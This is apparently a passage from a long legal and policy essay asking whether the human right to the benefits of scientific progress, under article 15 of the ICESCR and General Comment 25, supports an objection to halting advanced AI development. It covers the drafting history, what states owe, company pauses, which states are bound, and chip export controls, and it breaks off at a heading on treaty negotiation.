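# The human right to the benefits of scientific progress as an objection to halting AI

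## The right and the objection built on it

The right to science is the human right to take part in scientific progress and to enjoy its benefits and applications. Its main source in law is article 15(1)(b) of the United Nations' *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* (1966) ("the Covenant"), a treaty that commits states to rights such as health, education, food and work. The Covenant entered into force on 3 January 1976. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights ("the Committee"), a body of 18 independent experts, monitors how states comply with the Covenant and interprets its terms. The Committee's *General comment No. 25* (2020) ("General Comment 25") is the fullest official account of the right.

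Most writing on the right concerns who gets access to science. *Advocating for science progress as a human right* (Porsdam Mann, Donders and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 52 studies and found that access was the only theme common to all of them; 42 also noted a tension with patents and copyright. But the treaty's wording covers more than access, which matters for proposals to stop or delay the development of advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems and their planned successors. A halt here means any such measure, whether it is one company's pause or an international ban. If everyone has a right to the benefits of scientific progress, it seems people could object to a halt as a violation of that right, legally or at least morally.

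### What the texts provide

An older and looser version of the right appears in article 27(1) of the United Nations' *Universal Declaration of Human Rights*, which the General Assembly adopted on 10 December 1948 as a common standard rather than a treaty. The article covers culture and the arts as well as science, where it gives everyone a right "to share in scientific advancement and its benefits".

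The Covenant turned this into an obligation and added to it. Four of its provisions concern science:

- Article 15(1)(b): states recognise that everyone is entitled "to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications".
- Article 15(2): the steps that states take towards the full realisation of the right must include "those necessary for the conservation, the development and the diffusion of science and culture".
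- Article 15(3): states undertake to "respect the freedom indispensable for scientific research and creative activity".
- Article 15(4): states recognise "the benefits to be derived from the encouragement and development" of scientific and cultural contacts and cooperation between countries.

An opponent of a halt would probably rely most on the word "development" in article 15(2). A state that promises to take the steps necessary for the development of science seems to promise the opposite of a ban. But the promise covers science as a whole, and a state can develop science vigorously while halting one line of research. Article 15(3) is more specific because it protects researchers, but it covers research and not products. Article 15(4) is the weakest of the four because states only "recognise" some benefits there.

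### Drafting, 1945 to 1966

The idea came from Latin America. Schabas (2023), in *Codifying the human right to science*, traces both UN texts to a draft declaration of 31 December 1945 by the Inter-American Juridical Committee, a group of jurists. Under that draft, every person could share in the benefits of discoveries and inventions, and the state had a duty to encourage science and to protect citizens against uses of discoveries that would create fear and unrest. John Humphrey, the Canadian who directed the UN Secretariat's human rights division, kept the right in his 1947 outline but left out the duty to protect citizens. Smith (2020), in *Understanding the nature and scope of the right to science*, thinks the right might never have come up without Humphrey. It was nearly reduced to a line of the preamble, but in December 1947 a working group voted three to one, with two abstentions,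 to keep it as an article.

In June 1948 Peng-chun Chang of China proposed the phrase "share in scientific advancement", which he took from Francis Bacon, and the draft no longer mentioned benefits. The mention returned that autumn, after Cuba's delegate, Guy Pérez Cisneros, observed that "not everyone was sufficiently gifted to play a part in scientific advancement" and René Cassin of France agreed that such people should still share in what science yields. So the right also belongs to people who will never do any science, and in a dispute over AI its holders would include patients and workers as well as laboratory staff.

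The longest dispute was over what purpose science should serve. The Soviet Union wanted the Declaration to say that science should serve progress, peace and cooperation between peoples, but lost twice in 1948. Eleanor Roosevelt, for the United States, refused to put science "at the service of politics". The Soviet Union tried again in 1952, during work on the Covenant. Its delegate argued that states had to prohibit scientific activity designed to destroy mankind, but it lost again. In 1957 Czechoslovakia proposed a milder clause about peace. Greece objected that the state would judge whether research met the standard, and helped to defeat the clause by 35 votes to 21, with 16 abstentions.

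These votes give only limited support to either side of the argument about AI. Defenders of a halt cannot point to any words in article 15 that limit the protected science to harmless research. But most of the delegates who voted the clauses down feared a pretext for state control of scientists, and none of this was a vote for dangerous research. Cassin agreed with the Soviet aim but thought it did not belong in a declaration of rights. Smith found the same caution in the 1957 debate on the word "indispensable" in article 15(3). The Philippines feared that the word would let each state decide how much freedom research needed. Others wanted it for roughly that reason, and the United Kingdom held that no state could allow absolute freedom.

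The benefits clause was almost left out of the Covenant. In 1952 the United States proposed a text that protected the freedom of research but dropped the right to benefit. One Latin American delegate (Venezuela's according to Schabas, Chile's according to Smith) objected that in many countries people went without useful inventions because "powerful economic or political interests" had suppressed them. Poland and Uruguay moved to restore the clause, Roosevelt accepted, and the Commission on Human Rights adopted the article by 14 votes to none, with three abstentions. The delegate's objection is the closest the drafting record comes to a complaint about withheld technology, but it concerned existing inventions whose owners would not pay to bring them to the public, and nobody was discussing a government stopping a technology for fear of what it might do.

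The General Assembly's Third Committee approved the article in 1957 by 71 votes to none, with one abstention, and the Assembly adopted the whole Covenant on 16 December 1966. The delegates could agree almost unanimously because they had settled so little. Iraq's delegate complained that paragraph 1(b) was so vague that states could not tell what they were undertaking. The dispute over AI is about how to tell the good effects of research from the bad ones, and Smith concludes that the drafters never discussed this for the purposes of the right.

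### From neglect to General Comment 25

Very little came of the right for about sixty years. Smith attributes this at least partly to the right's vagueness, and Porsdam Mann and colleagues likewise cite the difficulty of working out what it implies. The Committee is also partly responsible. Yu (2025) notes in *The Complex Interplay Between Intellectual Property and the Right to Science* that the Committee interpreted the neighbouring rights, to authors' interests and to cultural life, more than a decade before it turned to science. At a public discussion in 2018, the Committee's chairperson, Maria Virginia Bras Gomes, conceded that it had not consistently dwelt on article 15 in its dialogues with states (UN Geneva 2018).

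Interest in the right began to grow in the late 2000s. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, helped to organise expert meetings in Galway, Amsterdam and Venice. The meetings produced the Venice Statement of July 2009, a first attempt to set out the content of the right, including what it implies about harm. Farida Shaheed, the UN's independent expert (Special Rapporteur) on cultural rights, published a report on the right in 2012. The Committee adopted General Comment 25 on 6 March 2020.

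In a general comment, the committee that monitors a treaty explains how it interprets part of that treaty. Global Campus of Human Rights calls General Comment 25 "authoritative guidance" in a short guide to it, and Porsdam Mann and colleagues expected it to strongly influence how international law on science develops. But states do not sign or ratify general comments. The Covenant binds them, and a government may argue that the Committee has misread it.

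The Committee's reading of the Covenant could be disputed on at least two points. Article 15(1)(b) contains only a right to "enjoy the benefits", but the Committee reads it as including a right to participate in scientific progress, partly because the French, Spanish and Russian versions of the Universal Declaration use verbs that mean "participate" where the English has "share". The Committee also holds that a restriction must be proportionate to its aim under article 4, which sets the conditions for restricting any Covenant right. Porsdam Mann and colleagues print "appropriate and proportionate" as a quotation from article 4, but neither adjective is in that article. Proportionality is an inference, perhaps a very good one, and much of any dispute over a halt would depend on it. Because the drafters left so much open, the Committee's reading probably carries more weight here than it would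 for a right that courts and governments had spent decades interpreting.

### What states owe, and how soon

The Committee divides what a state owes under the right into duties to respect, to protect and to fulfil.

To respect the right, a state must not interfere with it, directly or indirectly. The Committee's examples include ending internet censorship and removing obstacles to international collaboration between scientists, unless article 4 allows those obstacles. A government that banned the training of large AI models would have to justify the ban under this duty.

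To protect the right, a state must prevent others from interfering with it. For example, it must stop universities and laboratories from discriminating, and private investors from using their money to restrict researchers' freedom. If a company's decision to pause its own work raises any issue under the Covenant, the issue falls under this duty to protect. The complaint would be an awkward one, because it would fault a government for failing to make a company continue its work.

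Fulfilling the right requires laws, budgets and institutions. The Committee holds that states have a positive duty to promote the advancement of science, including through education and investment. If a state simply declines to fund advanced AI, this is the only duty at issue, and the state has considerable discretion because the Committee wants public money to go first to research on health, food and other basic needs.

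States need not achieve all this at once. Under article 2(1) of the Covenant, each undertakes to take steps, "to the maximum of its available resources", towards "achieving progressively the full realization" of the rights. This principle, known as progressive realisation, gives poor states time, though the Committee insists that they begin immediately or within a reasonably short period and take concrete, targeted steps. A state is therefore not in breach just because its people do not yet have the benefits of some new technology.

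The Committee applies a strong presumption against retrogressive measures, which are deliberate steps that reduce people's existing enjoyment of a right. Its examples include removing programmes that the development of science needs and changing laws in ways that reduce international collaboration. It accepts such measures only in exceptional circumstances, and only for as long as they remain necessary. The distinction between existing and prospective benefits is therefore important for AI. Switching off a system takes something from the people who use it, but it is much less clear that declining to build its successor reduces anyone's existing enjoyment of the right.

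### Four kinds of halt

"Halting AI" covers measures so different that no single verdict is likely to fit them all. Four cases mark out the range.

- **A company's own pause.** A developer stops training new models, or holds back a finished one, by its own choice. No state has ordered anything.
- **A national, time-limited ban on the largest training runs.** A training run is the computation by which a developer produces a model from data. A state could prohibit runs above some threshold of computing power for, say, two years. Smaller models, products already on sale and most academic work would continue.
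- **An international ban that also restricts research.** States agree to prohibit the development of advanced AI and, to stop anyone from getting round the prohibition, also forbid some research or its publication. This reaches the freedom of research under article 15(3) and international cooperation under article 15(4).
- **The withdrawal of systems already in use.** A state orders a working system off the market. Italy did this on a small scale when it blocked ChatGPT, the chatbot made by the company OpenAI, over privacy concerns; Yu dates the ban to April 2023, and access returned before the month was out.

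The measures also differ in who loses. Withdrawing a system already in use affects its current users, who know exactly what they have lost. A ban on large training runs mostly affects future beneficiaries, who can't be identified and may turn out to have lost nothing or to have been spared harm. An international ban on research also affects the researchers whose work it stops, and they are easy to identify.

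### The objection, premise by premise

Put as an argument, the objection runs as follows. The titles in brackets are those of the sections that test each premise.

1. Everyone has a right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications. (The Covenant settles this in law for the states that have joined it. For morality: *Whether there is a moral right to scientific progress*.)
2. Advanced AI falls under that right. (*Whether advanced AI is the kind of science the right protects*.)
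3. The right binds whoever imposes the halt. (*Who is bound by the right and who could bring a claim*.)
4. A halt restricts the right. (*The test applied to four ways of halting AI*.)
5. The restriction lacks an adequate justification. (*When a state may restrict science*, *Earlier bans tested against the right* and *Protection from the harms of science*, with the results applied in *The test applied to four ways of halting AI*.)

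If all five premises hold, the halt violates the right. If only the first four hold, whoever imposes the halt still owes the people it affects a good justification. That weaker conclusion is easier to defend, and a careful opponent of a halt might be content with it. The moral version of the objection differs mainly at premise 3, because a treaty binds the states that join it, while a moral right, if there is one, might also bind a company.

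No court ruling or scholarly paper that uses this argument against a halt to AI has come to light, and no state or campaign for the freedom of research seems to have made it, though it is simple enough that it may well appear in a consultation response somewhere. Yu's discussion of generative AI comes closest. He writes that "at first glance" the right calls for greater development of AI, and he has no doubt that further advances will bring the benefits the treaty is meant to secure. But he points out that the drafters had the abuse of science in the Second World War fresh in mind, and that the Committee accepts that some limitations may be necessary and wants global regulation of emerging technologies. Yu also warns against using human rights as trump cards in intellectual property disputes, and opponents of an AI halt should heed that warning too.

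So the objection is a reconstruction, built from the treaty texts and from arguments about other technologies. Porsdam Mann and colleagues worried that careless appeals to human dignity could obstruct important research, such as editing heritable genes in human embryos, unless people also weighed the right to science. The Committee wrote that prohibiting research on substances under international drug control is "in principle a limitation of this right", which must therefore meet the conditions of article 4. If a ban on cannabis research must meet those conditions, it is hard to see why a ban on AI research would not.

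## Whether advanced AI is the kind of science the right protects

Cannabis research is plainly science, but it is less obvious that the word covers a company training an AI model behind closed doors. The Covenant contains no definition that would settle this. The closest thing to an official definition is in paragraphs 4 to 11 of General Comment 25, where the Committee explains what it takes "science", "progress", "applications" and "benefits" to mean. Premise 2 of the objection, that advanced AI falls under the right, depends on how these terms are defined, and so does what people could claim if the premise is true.

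### The four terms

The Committee takes its definition of "science" from a recommendation that UNESCO adopted in 2017. The recommendation defines science as an organised attempt by humankind to discover how things cause and affect one another, through objective study of observed phenomena and "validation through sharing of findings and data and through peer review". The Committee adds that the word covers both the process of "doing science" and its results, meaning knowledge and applications. It counts knowledge as scientific only if it comes from critical inquiry and is testable and falsifiable, which excludes beliefs based only on tradition, revelation or authority.

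"Applications" are uses of science to meet the particular concerns and needs of the population. They include technology derived from scientific knowledge. The Committee's examples are medical, industrial and agricultural applications, and information and communications technology.

The "benefits" of science cover the material results of research, such as vaccines, fertilisers and instruments, as well as scientific knowledge itself and the part that science plays in forming "critical and responsible citizens". Users of a closed AI model get a material result but little of the knowledge that went into building it, because the company keeps that to itself. By critical citizens, the Committee partly means people with the faculties that doing science develops, and a system that answers people's questions for them could either strengthen or weaken those faculties.

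The Committee says least about "progress". It thinks the word emphasises the capacity of science to contribute to human well-being, and infers only that states should put the development of science for peace and human rights ahead of other uses. A defender of a halt might go further and argue that if progress means science that makes people better off, then a technology that threatens disaster is not progress, and nobody has a right to it. That argument would revive Greece's objection of 1957, that the state would be the judge. It seems better to read "progress" broadly here, and to consider harm when asking whether a state has good enough reasons for a restriction.

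### A model trained in secret

Suppose a company trains a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) without disclosing the data or methods it used. Outsiders may use and test the model, but they cannot check how the company produced it or repeat the work.

If sharing and peer review are part of science, advanced AI looks more like engineering protected by trade secrets. The International Science Council, a federation of scientific academies and associations, takes a similar view in *The right to participate in and benefit from science*, which defines science as knowledge that people can explain rationally, let their peers test, and apply reliably. The Committee also writes that secrecy is in principle "contrary to the integrity of science at the service of humanity".

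But this argument would also exclude much of drug companies' research, which is confidential too, and the Committee doesn't conclude that this research isn't science. It accepts that businesses carry out a significant proportion of scientific research and calls this compatible with the Covenant. It also treats rules that delay the sharing of research data as obstacles to the advancement of science, which would make no sense if unshared research were not science. UNESCO's definition describes an enterprise of humankind as a whole, and it is not clear that every project within it has to publish. A company's findings may well pass the Committee's other test, too. For example, the claim that a larger model will make fewer errors is falsifiable, even if nobody outside the company has the chance to test it.

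The influence of General Comment 25 depends on whether others accept it as legitimate, as Mazibrada, Plozza and Porsdam Mann point out in *Innovating in uncharted terrain*. A government that wanted to exclude a whole industry's research from the right would need a better reason than a borrowed phrase about peer review in a definition.

The opponent of a halt does not have to win this point anyway, because a model that fails as science may still count as an application. Its makers rely on a large body of published research in computer science, and the product is a form of information technology. The Committee includes AI in its list of fields with rapid "scientific and technological advancements". In paragraph 73 it writes that such technologies might enhance the enjoyment of Covenant rights, and it gives the "enormous gains in productivity and efficiency" that AI could bring as an example.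 (It warns in the same paragraph that AI could also increase unemployment and reinforce discrimination.)

A general-purpose model is not a perfect fit for the term "application", because an application meets a particular need and the model is not made for any particular one. The Committee refers to "applications of artificial intelligence in industry or services", which suggests that the model is the technology and the applications are what people do with it. A halt stops models, so someone who objects to it on behalf of the public has to connect the stopped model to a need it would have met. This is easy for a model already in use but partly guesswork for one that nobody has built.

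Others who have applied the right to AI have not worried about secrecy. In *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI*, Prabhakaran, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) hold that AI is especially relevant to the right because it is a scientific practice and because scientists use it to make progress in other fields. Their example is DeepMind's AlphaFold system, which predicted the structure of almost every known protein. Their conclusions are about who takes part in AI research and who gains from it, and they do not argue that the research must continue.

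The Committee promised in 2020 to monitor the effects of new technologies constantly. Its *General Comment No. 27*, on the environment and sustainable development, followed in November 2025 and does not mention AI. Surasky (2025) attacks this omission in *The Unforgivable Silence of the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights*. Any argument about AI must therefore still rely heavily on the few paragraphs from 2020.

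### Three different claims

Premise 2 looks sound for AI systems that already exist. They are at least applications of science, and people benefit from them. But people can claim different things under the right, and an argument about a halt can easily slide from one to another:

- The access claim is a claim to share in benefits that exist, without discrimination.
- The participation claim is a claim to take part in science, and in decisions about its direction.
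- The progress claim is a claim that science should continue to produce new knowledge and new applications.

A halt to future systems does not affect the access claim, since no government can deny people a benefit that does not exist. This fits the Committee's wording on access, under which states should provide the most advanced science "available at the time" and, in medicine, the best available applications. Someone relying on these passages could demand an existing model at an affordable price, but could hardly demand a successor that has not been built.

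Prabhakaran and colleagues show how far the access claim might extend. The Covenant recognises a right to the highest *attainable* standard of health, so if AI makes good care cheaper, more becomes attainable, and people might come to have a claim to AI services as part of that right. They mention the large-scale use of machine learning in India to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. Yet on this argument the entitlement grows only after the technology has changed what a country can afford. AI might keep expanding what is feasible, but they describe this further hope as an aspiration, not as something states owe.

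The participation claim is broader than a right to work as a scientist. The Committee rejects any rigid division between scientists who produce knowledge and a public that merely consumes it, and it counts "citizen science", meaning research by ordinary people, as participation. The International Science Council lists six rights under this heading, including the rights to test new hypotheses, challenge established knowledge, collaborate across borders and communicate findings. A ban on large training runs stops some people from doing the research they would choose, which raises an issue of freedom of research under article 15(3). But their complaint is about what they may do, not about the systems others would go without, so it would be the same if the research had been certain to fail. The participation claim can also help those who favor a halt, because people who have a say in the direction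 of science may use it to support one.

Only the claim to further progress bears directly on halting future AI systems, and it gets the least attention. Under the right to enjoy the benefits of science, the Council lists a right not to suffer discrimination, a right of equitable access to information and other resources, and a right to apply scientific knowledge to technology "for the good of humanity and the planet". The last is the closest the list comes to a right to further progress. It protects people who want to develop something, and the Council attaches to it a responsibility to minimise potential harms.

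### Progress in every field, or in science overall

The progress claim has a basis in the texts. The Committee lists availability as one of the right's five elements. Under paragraph 16, availability means that "scientific progress is actually taking place" and that knowledge and its applications reach people widely. States should direct their own resources, and coordinate the actions of others, to ensure this. The Committee ties availability to article 15(2) of the Covenant, in which states promise to take steps for the "development" of science, and it calls this development a common task to which all states should contribute. A wealthy government that closed its laboratories and relied on other countries' discoveries would presumably violate the right, even if it shared those discoveries fairly among its people.

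The right does not require a government to advance every field of science. Neither paragraph 16 nor article 15(2) mentions particular fields, and several other passages only make sense if the duty concerns science overall. The Committee tells states to put public money first into the areas of greatest need, which leaves less to spend elsewhere. It gives states a wide margin of discretion in choosing how to realise the right. It also lists "autonomous weapons based on artificial intelligence" with nuclear weapons among dangerous technologies, and wants states to make agreements that prevent or mitigate the risks. States that followed this guidance would violate the right if it required progress in every field.

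Paragraph 16 concerns what states must bring about, and it creates no duty to bring about more advanced AI. A ban may still raise an issue under the duty to respect the right, because promoting a field and refraining from banning it are different duties. A state does not have to fund or encourage research on cannabis, for example, but it may have to justify making that research a crime. The Committee's remark about drug research is therefore compatible with this reading of paragraph 16, even though a ban on such research affects only a small part of science.

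Yu finds a similar openness in paragraph 14, where the Committee requires steps to advance, protect and spread science. In his reading, the Committee is neutral about which of these a country should concentrate on, and does not make clear whether "advancement" refers to present or future inventors. He gives the example of COVID-19 vaccines. The right to health supports access to vaccines for existing variants, but it equally supports research on vaccines for future ones, and he doubts that human rights arguments can easily settle which should come first. A government could similarly cite paragraph 14 for developing better AI models or for bringing existing ones to schools and clinics that have none.

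A better argument against a halt is that AI affects research in other fields. In an issues paper for the 2025 and 2026 work of the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development (CSTD), the Commission's secretariat describes AI as an established general-purpose technology that could further accelerate the transformation of research and development. If biologists, chemists and engineers come to depend on advanced AI, halting it could slow science as a whole, and paragraph 16 would apply even on the reading that favours states.

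This argument has some force, but the general usefulness of AI is not enough to support it. Scientists would keep the models they already have, and specialised tools such as AlphaFold could continue to improve under a ban on the largest training runs. Science would still advance, though more slowly than it might have, and paragraph 16 does not require a particular rate of progress. To show a failure of availability, an opponent of a halt would need evidence that research had nearly stopped, or that it had slowed badly in an area where the Committee imposes a stronger duty, such as the treatment of disease.

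It would also matter whether the same results could be achieved another way. Yu argues that if another way of rewarding inventors promotes innovation equally well and raises fewer human rights concerns, it is difficult to claim that the right to science strongly supports patents. By the same reasoning, if specialised AI tools could find new medicines as well as a much more powerful general system could, and with less danger, the right would give little support to building the general system. Whether they could is a scientific question, and the answer may change as general systems improve.

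### Which research comes first

The Committee's priorities show which parts of AI research have the best claim to a state's support. In paragraph 6, the Committee puts peace and human rights ahead of other uses of science. Paragraph 52 lists the core obligations, the minimum that states must meet as a priority. These include ensuring access to applications of science that are critical to health and other Covenant rights. They also include giving priority, when allocating public resources, to research where there is the greatest need for progress in health, food and other basic needs, with special regard to vulnerable groups. Elsewhere the Committee adds innovations that serve people living in poverty, and better means of preventing and treating disease.

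Advanced AI has no fixed place in this order, because a laboratory could use the same model to study malaria, write advertisements or guide a weapon. A government that paid for computing power to help its hospitals diagnose more patients would be following paragraph 52 closely. It would have more trouble citing the paragraph to justify a general race towards more capable systems, unless it could explain which needs the race would meet and why spending the money on clinics would not meet them sooner.

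Giving priority to science that serves basic needs does not forbid other research. Most of science, including astronomy and pure mathematics, would do badly if every project had to serve a basic need. And the core obligation on funding concerns public money, while private investors pay for much of the work on frontier models. The priorities help a government explain why it does not subsidise advanced AI, but they do not by themselves explain why it should stop a company from developing such systems at its own expense.

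### Yu on generative AI, and proposals for a right to AI

Yu concludes that the Committee's recommendations in General Comment 25, taken together, give the right "more of a constraining function", although he allows that one could also describe it as enabling. He points to the recommendations on global regulation, on decisions within a human rights framework, and on job loss and the control of data. His first impression, before he read the Comment more closely, was that the right calls for more development of generative AI. Yu also cites Alexandra Xanthaki, the UN's Special Rapporteur on cultural rights since 2021, who holds that the right to take part in science includes a right *not* to take part. In her view, people should be able to refuse to hand over their data, and should not have to accept an innovation just because someone has labelled it progress.

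Yu thus sees the argument about generative AI as partly within the right to science, as well as between that right and others. This seems correct, and it counts against treating the right as simply a reason for more AI. But it only modestly helps the case for a halt. The recommendations Yu relies on are about regulating AI and spreading its benefits, and a state can follow all of them while companies continue to train larger models. A right not to take part would protect a person who refuses to use a chatbot, but it would not obviously entitle that person to stop others from using one.

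In *Position: The Right to AI*, Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) argue that AI has become a kind of infrastructure and that those who live with it should have the power to govern it. They build partly on article 27 of the Universal Declaration and partly on the "Right to the City", the French philosopher Henri Lefebvre's idea that residents should shape the places they live in. They rank ways of governing AI by how much influence people have. On the lowest tier, people are consumers who use AI services and perhaps fill in a survey. Local AI councils, public audits and collective ownership of data would give them more control.

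Despite its name, the "right to AI" that Mushkani and colleagues propose is a version of the participation claim. They want communities to help set AI's objectives, its constraints and the level of acceptable risk. A community with that power could decide that some system should never be built. An opponent of a halt who cited this right as a right to more AI would be attributing to them a claim they do not make.

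Kriebitz, Corrigan and colleagues (2025), in *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI*, discuss another possible basis for the objection, the right to development. The UN General Assembly declared in 1986 that all peoples are entitled to take part in, contribute to and enjoy economic, social, cultural and political development. A poor country might argue that a halt would keep it at its present level of development just as a technology appeared that could help it catch up. Kriebitz and colleagues are more concerned that AI will widen the gap between rich and poor countries. They also acknowledge that the right to development has been more contested than the rights in article 15, so the argument would probably be harder to win in law. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) examines whether human rights give everyone a claim to benefit from advanced technology.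 That is largely a moral question, and the claim would in any case concern how benefits are shared.

### Three cases

Suppose first that a public laboratory uses an AI tool to search for new antibiotics and publishes its methods. This is science on any reading of the UNESCO definition, it leads to medical applications, and the Committee wants states to give such work priority. A state that banned the tool would need a strong justification. But a tool built for one task is not advanced AI, and a halt aimed at the most capable general-purpose systems would not affect it. The case is harder if the laboratory relies on a general-purpose model to read the literature and plan experiments. A halt would then stop that model from improving, and patients could complain that progress had slowed in a field where the need is greatest. This is probably the best factual ground for the objection. The objection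 would need evidence that a more capable general model would speed up the search, and that better specialised tools would not do so just as well.

A chatbot already in use is an application of science, even though it may not be a contribution to science if its maker is secretive. Its users benefit from it in the ordinary sense, so they have an access claim, which is stronger if they depend on the chatbot for something like education or medical information. A government order to take it off the market would directly affect that claim, but a ban on training its successor would not, because users would still have the existing chatbot. The Committee's promise of the most up-to-date science covers only what is "available at the time", which excludes a successor that doesn't exist yet.

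Supporters of a halt are most concerned about the planned superintelligent system, which would outperform people at nearly every intellectual task, and the definitions fit this case worst. The system has no users and meets no need yet, so the access claim has nothing to apply to. The research leading to it may be science, in which case the researchers have a claim of their own. Everyone else has to rely on the progress claim, but paragraph 16 requires progress in science overall, not the creation of this particular system.

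Opponents of a halt can reply that an advanced AI system might do more for medicine than every existing laboratory, and that it would be strange for a right to progress to ignore this. That is a serious reply if the prediction is right. But the Committee values science for what people gain from doing it as well as for its products, and people might do much less science once a machine did it better. The Committee also interprets "progress" as contributing to human well-being, and the two sides disagree about whether the system would do that at all.

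## Who is bound by the right and who could bring a claim

In law, premise 3 of the objection, that the right binds whoever imposes the halt, depends first on which states have joined the Covenant.

### Which states have joined

The United Nations Covenant had 173 parties in July 2026, including China, the United Kingdom and all 27 members of the European Union. The United States is not a party. It signed the Covenant on 5 October 1977 but has never ratified it, and ratification is the step by which a signatory agrees to be bound. Andorra, Comoros, Cuba and Palau are the only other states that have signed but not ratified it. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Singapore have not signed.

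People can complain to the Committee about a state only if that state has also joined a second treaty, the United Nations' *Optional Protocol to the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* (2008), in force since 5 May 2013. The Dutch Treaty Database's entry for the *Optional Protocol* lists 31 parties. Nine are EU members: Belgium, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, Portugal, Slovakia and Spain. For some of the states that matter most to AI, the position is as follows, with the year in which each one ratified or acceded:

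| State | Covenant | Optional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Signed 1977, not ratified | Not a party |
| China | 2001 | Not a party |
| United Kingdom | 1976 | Not a party |
| France | 1980 | 2015 |
| Germany | 1973 | 2023 |
| Netherlands | 1978 | Signed 2009, not ratified |
| Japan | 1979 | Not a party |
| South Korea | 1990 | Not a party |

This leaves a large gap in the legal objection, because most frontier developers are American. A ban by the US Congress on the largest training runs would probably do more to stop advanced AI than one by any other legislature, and it could not breach the Covenant. A state that has signed a treaty should not defeat the treaty's object and purpose, but it is hard to argue that a pause in one branch of computing does that. The objection could still apply to a Chinese ban, or to a British ban that stopped work at Google DeepMind, which is based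 in London.

An American who wanted to rely on international law could instead invoke, for example, the *American Declaration of the Rights and Duties of Man* (1948). Its article XIII includes a right to share in the benefits of intellectual progress, "especially scientific discoveries". The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights accepts petitions against the United States under the declaration, but it can only make recommendations, and the US government holds that the declaration is not binding on it.

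### When a company stops by itself

A developer that chooses to stop training models, as some did for a time in 2026, does not place a limitation on the right. Article 4 of the Covenant concerns limitations that states impose by law, and companies are not parties to the treaty. An objector therefore has to rely on the state's duty to protect. Philosophers disagree about whether a moral right would bind a company directly.

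Paragraph 43 of General Comment 25 gives "preventing access to knowledge" as an example of the interference that states must prevent. A developer that finishes a model and withholds it may be doing this. On that reading, however, so is every company that keeps a trade secret, and the Committee accepts that private research is compatible with the Covenant.

The Committee's recommendations on neglected diseases are a better guide. Companies mostly ignore these diseases because treating them would earn too little. The Committee tells states to pay for the missing research themselves or to offer incentives, such as a reward for bringing a new treatment to market. It does not tell them to make companies do the research. If every developer paused and a government thought its people needed more advanced AI, the equivalent step would be to fund the work.

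The Committee is more willing to override companies when a product already exists. It wants states to use compulsory licences where necessary to secure essential medicines. Such a licence lets other manufacturers make a patented drug without the owner's consent. If hospitals came to depend on an AI system and its maker withdrew it, the state might have a duty to do something similar. This would be harder in practice, because rivals can learn how to make a drug from its published patent, but a developer can keep a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) secret.

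The right may even protect some pauses. According to the Committee, freedom of research includes the freedom to decide the aims of one's research, to question the ethical value of a project, and to withdraw from it for reasons of conscience. Scientists who stop building a system because they think it dangerous are using that freedom. The case is less clear if managers order the pause and the scientists want to continue. The scientists could cite the state's duty to keep private investors from restricting researchers' freedom. But employers routinely decide which projects their staff work on, and these scientists could try to continue elsewhere.

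It can also be hard to tell a company's choice from a state's order. Suppose officials told a developer that it would lose its government contracts unless it stopped training. The pause would be formally voluntary, but there would be a good case for treating it as the state's act. The government might then be in a worse legal position than if it had passed a statute, because limitations on the right have to be set by law.

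Paragraphs 75 and 84 add duties to regulate companies. The Committee wants states to require companies, especially big technology companies, to carry out human rights due diligence, which means checking whether their activities could violate people's rights and acting to prevent it. Under paragraph 84, states must also give victims a remedy and regulate and monitor the multinational companies they can control, so that these companies respect the right to science abroad. For example, the United Kingdom would have to act if a British developer tested a medical AI system on patients in another country without their consent.

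But a company can respect a right by not interfering with it, and neither paragraph contains a duty to keep supplying a product or to invent new ones. Paragraph 84 also has the same gap as the Covenant, because the United States, whose government is best placed to control most frontier developers, is not a party. Ireland is a party and hosts the European headquarters of several American technology companies. It can regulate what those subsidiaries do, but they are unlikely to decide whether the parent company trains its next model.

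### People in other countries

Suppose the United Kingdom bans large training runs, and one of the models it stops would have helped doctors in Kenya diagnose disease. Both countries are parties to the Covenant. Have the Kenyan patients been wronged?

General Comment 25 offers them some support. The Committee holds that states have extraterritorial obligations, meaning duties to people outside their territory. It wants developed states to help build up science in developing ones and the benefits of scientific progress to be shared internationally, particularly with people in poverty. But these are mainly duties to help and to share, and the United Kingdom could fulfil them by giving Kenyan hospitals affordable access to existing models. None of the passages on extraterritorial obligations requires a state to continue a line of research because foreigners might one day gain from it. Such a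 duty would be almost impossible to limit, because nearly every decision about a research budget affects somebody abroad.

The patients would have a stronger complaint if British companies continued to develop and sell medical AI at home and the government stopped them only from selling it to Kenya. The benefit would then exist, and the government would be keeping particular people from it.

### Export controls and sanctions

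The dispute over chips resembles that second case. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. In paragraph 52, the Committee lists as a core obligation the duty to foster international scientific cooperation without restricting "the movements of persons, goods and knowledge" more than article 4 allows. Chips are goods, and a modern AI laboratory can do little without them. On a natural reading, a party to the Covenant must justify blocking their export for research.

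The United States is not a party to the Covenant, but its allies the Netherlands and Japan are. Companies in both countries make machines that chip factories need, and both governments restrict exports of the most advanced ones. A Chinese researcher would therefore have a better legal complaint against the Dutch government than against the American one. The researcher could not take it to the Committee, however, because neither the Netherlands nor Japan has joined the Optional Protocol. The Dutch government would presumably reply that the controls protect security. Article 4 allows limits on a right to promote "the general welfare in a democratic society" but does not list national security as a ground, so the government would have to show that general welfare includes security, and perhaps also whose welfare counts.

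States that object to such restrictions have more often relied on the right to development. For years, majorities in the UN General Assembly have adopted resolutions against "unilateral coercive measures", meaning sanctions and similar pressure that the Security Council has not authorised. The resolutions describe these measures as obstacles to human rights, including the right to development. Western governments, which impose many of the sanctions, usually vote against the resolutions, so they are not settled law. The Committee took a more moderate line in its General Comment No. 8 of 1997. It held that those who impose sanctions must take full account of the Covenant rights of the target country's people and must respond if vulnerable groups suffer disproportionately, but it did not condemn sanctions as such. On that approach, a hospital that lost its diagnostic software would have a much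 stronger complaint than a laboratory that could not buy enough chips for its next model.

This dispute also matters to supporters of a halt. A country that banned large training runs at home would have an obvious reason to keep its chips out of countries without a ban. It might then have to defend restricting researchers in those countries as well as its own.

### Negotiating a treaty

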